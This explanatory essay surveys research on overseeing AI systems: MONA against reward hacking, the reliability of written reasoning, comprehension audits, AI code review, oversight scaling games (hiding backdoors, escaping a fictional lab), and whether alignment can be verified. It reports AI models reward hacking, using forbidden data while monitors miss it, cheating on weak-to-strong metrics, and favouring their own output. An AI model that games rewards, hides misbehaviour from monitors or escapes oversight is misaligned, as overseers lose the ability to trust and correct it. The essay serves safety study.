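An overseer who wants better forecasts might try each action out and see what happens. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this by having a fixed model finish the task and using the reward it earned as the approval. Reward hacking returned, because the system learned to act in ways that led the fixed model to produce the undesired result. MONA therefore works only if the overseer sets rewards without looking at what the actions led to, which is the sort of evidence that outcome scores and audits rely on. The hospital could still run a trial of the finished program, as long as nobody used the results to reward individual steps.

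The overseer is free to think hard about the forecast, for example by commissioning research on a proposed step or letting people bet on its value. But using more capable forecasters carries a risk, because traders in a prediction market might see that a step will lead to a high score and bid up its price without mentioning that the score will come from a trick.

MONA also does not prevent all reward hacking. A system can still cheat within one step, for example by writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. It also has an incentive to make its current step look better than it is. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people can usually detect such cheating more easily than a scheme spread over many steps, and they advise developers to make each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. That limit could be severe for a very capable system,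 because such a system might do great harm in one short step.

### The good plans that are lost

MONA's drawback comes from the same calculation as its benefit. Suppose the 20 points in the earlier example had been real, and the action that looked pointless was the start of a brilliant plan. Under MONA, the comparison would still be 5 against 1, and the plan would be rejected. AlphaGo's Move 37 baffled the best human players, so an overseer would have given it little approval. Farquhar and colleagues think a system trained with MONA would find such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn.

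In the hospital's case, an AI system trained this way would probably never have written the insulin rules. The committee would not have to puzzle over rules it can't understand, but if the rules really are better, patients would miss the benefit. Whether avoiding such strategies is worth it depends on how many of them are good and how bad the others are. Nobody knows this in general, and a method that prevents a system from learning them can't help anyone find out.

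The loss is smaller than it would be if the system could only imitate people. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval correctly estimates how well an expert would do from each point onwards, the system will do at least as well as the expert, and it may do better. People often recognise a good idea that they would not have had. The system could also explain an unfamiliar step before the overseer scores it. A sound explanation would let people foresee a plan that they would otherwise not have foreseen, but explaining steps also gives the system a chance to talk the overseer into a bad plan.

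Developers could also compromise by letting the system learn from the next few rewards instead of only the immediate one. In the camera experiment, looking further ahead helped the agent cope with poor forecasts but made cheating more likely. Farquhar and colleagues meant MONA for systems whose mistakes people might not notice. In 2025 they did not recommend it for existing systems, whose mistakes they thought people could still detect and correct.

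### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so an overseer has steps to read. Lightman and colleagues hoped that rewarding good steps would lead models to reason in ways that people endorse. But Uesato and colleagues had already cautioned that the text need not represent a model's internal reasoning. Most of that reasoning happens in a neural network's numerical activity, so a reviewer can find that every written sentence is true and still not know what produced the answer.

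Sometimes the text has to be informative. Fan and colleagues consider a model that reads a solution, writes out its thoughts and then gives a verdict on whether the solution is correct. They prove that the information its text contains about which steps are right is at least

(uncertainty about the verdict before the model writes anything) − (uncertainty due to its errors) − (uncertainty that would remain even if one knew which steps were right).

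Suppose the model could only guess the verdict at first, which is one bit of uncertainty, and ends up wrong 5% of the time, which leaves at most about 0.29 bits of uncertainty. If knowing the steps would leave 0.1 bits of doubt about the verdict, and the model could work them out only in the text, then the text must contain at least 0.61 bits about the steps.

In an experiment that supports this, Fan and colleagues rewarded a small model only for correct verdicts, and its score for finding the first wrong step rose from 60.3 to 85.2. But the guarantee disappears when a model can tell the answer immediately, because the initial uncertainty is then close to zero. The theorem also doesn't show that people can read the information, or that the text gives the model's actual reasons in any particular case. Written reasoning is therefore most trustworthy on problems the model can't solve without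 it.

Models also often give poor reasons for correct verdicts. Of the invalid proofs in the tests by Kong and colleagues, GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% but gave an explanation that matched the experts' analysis for only 55.1%. So about a quarter of its correct rejections came with a wrong or incomplete explanation. The model may have relied on those bad reasons, so the mismatch does not prove that its explanations misrepresented how it reached its verdicts. But a reviewer who trusted such an explanation because the verdict was right would have been misled either way.

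Evidence from training is more worrying. In an experiment on loan decisions, Farquhar and colleagues found that ordinary training taught a model to use information it was supposed to ignore, while a monitor that read everything the model wrote found almost nothing wrong. MONA prevented the model from learning to do this. Monitoring failed differently in a real incident, when Anthropic's monitors excused Claude Mythos 5's attack because the model had written that it was in a simulation.

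Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, because the training removes the misbehaviour that the monitor can see and may leave the rest. A developer who wants to learn something from a model's written reasoning therefore has a strong reason not to reward the model for how that reasoning looks. This is a problem for process supervision, which usually rewards the model for how its reasoning looks.

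Written reasoning is much better at revealing problems than at ruling them out. If a model writes that it is about to break a rule, a reviewer should stop it. But innocent-looking reasoning is evidence that the model is doing no harm only to the extent that a harmful model would probably have written something else.

### When every step looks fine

All three practices can fail even if the overseer judges each step well. One reason is that small risks add up, as when an argument in a debate depends on every one of its claims being true. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) points out that a process with 100 steps, each 99% likely to be right, gets 99 steps right on average but usually contains at least one mistake. A system rewarded for each good step can therefore score very well even though most of the processes it completes are invalid. For a 95% chance that all 100 steps are right, each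 would have to be about 99.95% reliable.

Other failures contain no wrong step. Each of the ten tests in the sorting experiment was correct, and a reviewer could have approved them one by one. The problem was that they were all the same. Lightman and colleagues had a similar problem in the first phase of their labelling, when they built solutions one approved step at a time. Some solutions got stuck in long runs of steps that "said reasonable things" but made hardly any progress.

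Suppose the AI system proposes 30 changes to the insulin program's rules, each raising the dose for a certain group of patients by 1%. The committee might reasonably accept any one of them as too small to matter, but together they raise the dose by about 35%, since 1.01³⁰ is about 1.35. MONA removes the incentive to plan such a sequence, but it might not prevent one, because training will reward all 30 increases if each looks slightly helpful to the overseer.

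There are also steps that nobody can judge in isolation. Emadi's examples are a proof step that looks irregular but is valid in context, and a component that people can test only after assembly. In such cases, validity is a property of the whole sequence. Changing one number in the insulin rules may be another such step, because whether 1.8 is better than 2.1 depends on everything else the program does.

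The committee could instead review larger pieces, such as all 30 changes together, and it would then notice the 35% increase. But members would have to understand more of the program at once, and a piece large enough to have a clear purpose may again be more than they can follow.

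## Requiring human understanding or handing review to other AI systems

If the committee cannot follow the insulin program either piece by piece or as a whole, it can refuse to approve the program until somebody understands it, or it can ask another AI system to review it. Software companies already face this choice because AI agents write code faster than people can read it. Bodkin and colleagues think approval means nothing if the people giving it do not understand the work. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the opposite view from the software company StrongDM, whose instructions to its AI agents include the rule that code "must not be reviewed by humans".

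### An oral exam for researchers

Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who says that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". They propose comprehension audits, which are oral exams for the staff of AI companies. Independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as a finished experiment or a change to how a model is trained. It may include hundreds of code changes, most written by AI. The auditors then question the people who directed the work and accepted its results, however much of it AI did. The staff get too little notice to cram and may use AI during the exam to find and display material, but not to answer for them.

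The team has to understand the work collectively, so at least one person must be able to answer questions about each important point. How deeply they must understand it depends on the subject.

| Depth required | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the code behaves, and why the team made its decisions |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | The model's inner workings and the root causes of its behaviour |

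One critical gap is enough to fail. The company must stop developing that piece of work and pause the release of every system that depends on it, even for internal use, until the team closes the gap. After repeated failures, the responsible unit loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases. Nobody is punished individually, which gives people less reason to cheat.

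The exemption for a model's inner workings is unavoidable, because nobody at any AI company could pass without it. But it weakens the claim that approval without comprehension is meaningless. A team could pass even if nobody could explain its model's behaviour, as long as the team understood how it had built and tested the model. The insulin program would probably fail by the same standard, because the auditors expect people to explain why their code works. If the AI system had produced a neural network instead of readable rules, the exemption might have covered the hospital's ignorance.

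### What European law asks overseers to understand

According to Bodkin and colleagues, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design systems classed as high-risk so that the people overseeing them can understand their capabilities and limitations, but it does not specify how well. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that under the Act, overseers should be able to watch for anomalies, guard against over-relying on the system, interpret its outputs, and override or reverse them. They object that such rules do little to address whether people can realistically do all this at each decision.

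Knowing a system's limitations is easier than knowing why each of its outputs is right. A doctor who knows that nobody had tested the insulin program on pregnant patients might override it for one without being able to explain any of its doses. So Article 14 seems to require less than a comprehension audit does, although a strict reading of "interpret" could narrow the difference.

### What happens to review when AI writes the code

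*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests (proposed code changes). By April 2026 the engineers had roughly done so. The company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them.

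The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The total also grew, with 3,100 changes later for every 1,000 at the start, so the number with no human review rose about ninefold, from about 110 to about 990.

Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of changes, down from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Even so, changes written by AI took about 20% longer to go from first human review to final acceptance than comparable changes by the same author.

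The share of code changes that engineers reversed did not rise, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But a company reverses a change only when somebody notices a problem, so this measure would miss a hidden security hole or code that will be hard to maintain.

Bodkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. People still reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no trace of AI, but they wrote less than half as many comments per line. For changes with traces of AI, comments per line fell to 36% of the 2024 rate. People reviewed less than 30% of changes from accounts that submit them in bulk, down from about 50%.

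Comments per line could have fallen without reviewers becoming careless. If people write 183% more code and reviewers write the same number of comments, comments per line will fall to about 35% of the earlier rate, which is close to what Bodkin and colleagues found.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the interviewers also worked. The developers set limits before an agent started, planned with it, watched it work and reviewed the result. But they had trouble reviewing agent-written code, and they used shortcuts such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. That shortcut would have failed in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, where trained models wrote faulty programs that passed every test an evaluator tried.

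These studies mostly show that reviewers lacked time, not that they could not have understood the changes if they had been given a day to study each one. The hospital committee's problem is different, because more time might not help its members.

### Losing the ability to check

Extra time for review helps less if reviewers lack the skill to use it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using a software library that was new to them. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

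The programmers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, about 15% of the marks, though the paper reports it as 17%. They were not significantly faster. The score gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill people need most when they review AI-written code.

The four people who had the assistant write everything averaged 39% on the quiz, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the second group may have been more interested in learning.

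*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) distinguishes people still learning a skill from those who already have it. Shen and Tamkin studied the first group. Their trial suggests that beginners who rely on AI may never become good reviewers, but it doesn't show that experts lose what they know.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that experts deteriorate too, because "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. They also describe approval fatigue, in which people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions stop paying attention. If developers then train new agents on those approvals, they may reward actions that nobody really checked. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers and deliberately slowing people down at important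 decisions.

### The price of requiring comprehension

No AI company has tried comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. That is a small commitment for a large AI company. Auditing 22 randomly chosen pieces of work would give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if a tenth of the company's work would fail an audit. If only a twentieth would fail, the same chance would require 45 audits.

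The larger burden is the time staff would spend understanding everything the auditors might ask about. At He and colleagues' company, restoring the earlier workload per reviewer would have taken about twice as many reviewers or half as much code. A company that slows down to do this could fall behind one that does not, so Bodkin and colleagues want governments to eventually make the audits compulsory. They also expect the audits to improve work that the auditors never examine, citing a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation.

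Requiring comprehension is hardest to defend when no amount of training would make the work comprehensible. If nobody can ever explain the insulin rules, a pause until somebody does is a permanent ban, and patients stay on the old program even if the new one is better. The same rule would have stopped doctors from prescribing lithium. A ban may be justified for the systems that concern Bodkin and colleagues, which help to build more powerful AI, because a mistake there could be very hard to undo. It is much harder to justify for a hospital that could try the program on 100 patients and switch it off if they did badly.

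### Guards and Houdinis

Some researchers already let AI systems do much of the reading. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another, who posts as roon, said there was "really no choice" but to have one copy of a model read what another had written.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues estimated how well a weaker AI system can oversee a stronger one. They used four games in which one side, the Houdini, tries to get away with something and the other, the Guard, tries to stop it. They rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess. The chance that a Guard rated G beats a Houdini rated H is

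1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A Guard has a 50% chance of winning against a Houdini with the same rating, and about a 9% chance against one rated 400 points higher. Each model had separate ratings as a Guard and as a Houdini. Engels and colleagues then worked out how these ratings rose with the model's general ability, using scores from a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The last column below gives their estimates for a system 400 points above its overseer in general ability.

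| Game | What the Houdini tries to do | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Secretly eliminate villagers without being voted out | 13.5% |
| Debate | Persuade a judge to accept a wrong answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a flaw in a program that still passes its tests | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the other three games, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time, whereas a player acting at random would almost never win the others.

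The estimates allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Smaller gaps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. If each of three checks succeeds 80% of the time, all three succeed only 51% of the time. Engels and colleagues chose the number of checks that gave the best overall chance in each game, and success still generally fell as the total gap grew.

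These percentages are poor forecasts of real oversight. The models misbehaved because the researchers told them to, the hidden flaws were often obvious to people, and the estimates depend on trends in the games continuing in a straight line. In the code game, more capable Houdinis won more often because more of the flaws they inserted worked, not because they hid them better.

A chain of overseers would still need to be extremely reliable. If each new generation of AI has a 10% chance of escaping control and an escape is permanent, the chance of getting through seven generations safely is about 48%.

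### A weak teacher and a strong student

A weaker overseer might also train a stronger system instead of trying to catch it. To study this, researchers have a weak model show a stronger one how to do a task, mistakes included. If the student only imitates its teacher, it will do no better than the teacher. But a capable student may already know how to do the task well and need the examples only to see what the teacher wants. Researchers measure its success by the share of the performance gap it recovers:

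(student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's best possible score − teacher's score).

Suppose the teacher scores 60% and the student would score 80% if it learned from correct answers. If the student scores 75% after learning from the weak teacher instead, it has recovered three quarters of the gap.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), AI systems tried to find better ways to do this training. Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and recovered 0.23 of the gap between two small models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on it for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 0.97.

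Their best method also did well on mathematics (0.94) and fairly well on coding (0.47), though they had used neither to develop it. The method made no statistically significant difference when Anthropic used it to train Claude Sonnet 4 on its production systems. Anthropic notes that it tested only one method there and used a simple scoring method, but also that the copies tended to find tricks that suited the particular models and data they were given.

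Some copies cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it had the student choose that answer and ignore the teacher. Another was supposed to have the student predict whether code was correct, but it ran the code itself and read off the result. Anthropic caught both tricks and disqualified them.

It could do so because people could still follow what the copies had done. The researchers also had the correct answers, which they needed to calculate every score. An overseer with neither advantage could have mistaken the tricks for progress.

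People may also be worse teachers than the weak model if they consistently reward the same mistake. A student model can learn to ignore mistakes that follow no pattern, but it may learn to treat a consistent mistake as what people want.

### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

Several AI reviewers are much better than one only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 10% of flaws. If they err independently, about one flaw in 1,000 will get past all three. But if half the flaws each one misses are of a kind that no current model notices, at least 5% of flaws will get past all three, and adding more current models as reviewers will not catch that 5%.

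Models share mistakes. In a proof-checking study by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, four leading models all got the same 26 of 200 proofs wrong. In Anthropic's experiment, copies of Claude that weren't given different starting suggestions quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress than copies that were. Even vague suggestions were enough to vary their ideas, so a company can make copies more varied without building a new model. But the experiment doesn't show that these copies would notice different flaws.

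Models may also be biased towards their own work. The research group Epoch AI tested recent models on tasks from its own research and reported in November 2026 that they preferred their own output to better human work. This bias could make a model too lenient when it reviews code that it or a similar model wrote. By the end of He and colleagues' study, AI was writing about 90% of the company's changes and reviewing 84% of them, so a mistake shared by authors and reviewers could easily have reached customers.

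A company can measure part of this problem by planting flaws and counting how many its reviewers miss. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues to go further by directing an AI system to sabotage research and checking whether the company's oversight catches it. Such tests are useful, but they cover only sabotage that a person or an AI system has thought of.

### Who checks the last reviewer?

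Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no chain of AI reviewers can guarantee that a general AI system will stay safe. The argument has four steps:

1. No method can determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour is safe. This follows from Rice's theorem of 1953, which extends the result that no method can determine whether every program stops.
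2. If a system can rewrite itself, no method can always determine beforehand whether it will still be safe afterwards.
3. A reviewer weaker than the system can examine only part of its behaviour, so the system could misbehave in the rest.
4. A reviewer strong enough to examine all of it is itself a general system that can rewrite itself, so it needs a reviewer too.

Any finite chain therefore ends with a reviewer that nobody has certified, and adding another reviewer only moves the problem up a level.

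The fourth step is the weakest. Gumbau Mezquita gives a reason why the reviewer must be able to carry out any computation, but also assumes that the reviewer rewrites itself. Developers can freeze the reviewer, and the paper's result about rewriting does not apply to a system whose behaviour has stopped changing.

Rice's theorem also leaves room for proofs about particular programs, such as the one behind Breitner's proof checker. An overseer can reject every program that lacks a suitable proof. This will rule out some safe programs, but it can rule out all the unsafe ones without contradicting the theorem.

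The third step relies on a system that behaves well on exactly the cases the reviewer will examine and badly on others. Building such a system requires knowing those cases in advance, which is impossible if the reviewer chooses them at random after the system is finished. A long run of random tests without a failure is then good evidence that failures are rare. It is not a guarantee, and a system that recognised the tests could still pass them and fail elsewhere. But Gumbau Mezquita's theorems are about guarantees, and most oversight has to work without them.

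### Checking one output

An overseer usually has to judge a particular output, which is a much smaller task than certifying everything a system might do. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a computer can settle any single finite case by search, although this may take impossibly long. A certificate, such as the factors of 8,051, can make even that search unnecessary. A worst-case theorem about whole systems therefore has very little bearing on whether people can check a particular result.

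The insulin program is a harder case because it is one system's output but will also make decisions about patients nobody has tested it on. Still, its possible inputs are finite. Suppose it sets each dose from a patient's last five glucose readings, all whole numbers from 20 to 600, which gives 581⁵, or about 66 trillion, possible combinations. A thousand processors, each trying a million combinations a second, could check in about 18 hours that no dose exceeds a fixed maximum. With two more readings, the search would take about 700 years, so the committee would need a proof instead. Neither the search nor the proof would show whether patients will recover.

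Gumbau Mezquita's point about rewriting is more useful to the hospital. If an AI system revises the insulin rules every week, a check on this week's rules does not cover next week's. If the hospital starts using a new version before the check is finished, it will treat some patients under unchecked rules. It can prevent this by keeping the old version in use until the new one passes, though patients will then wait longer for any improvement.
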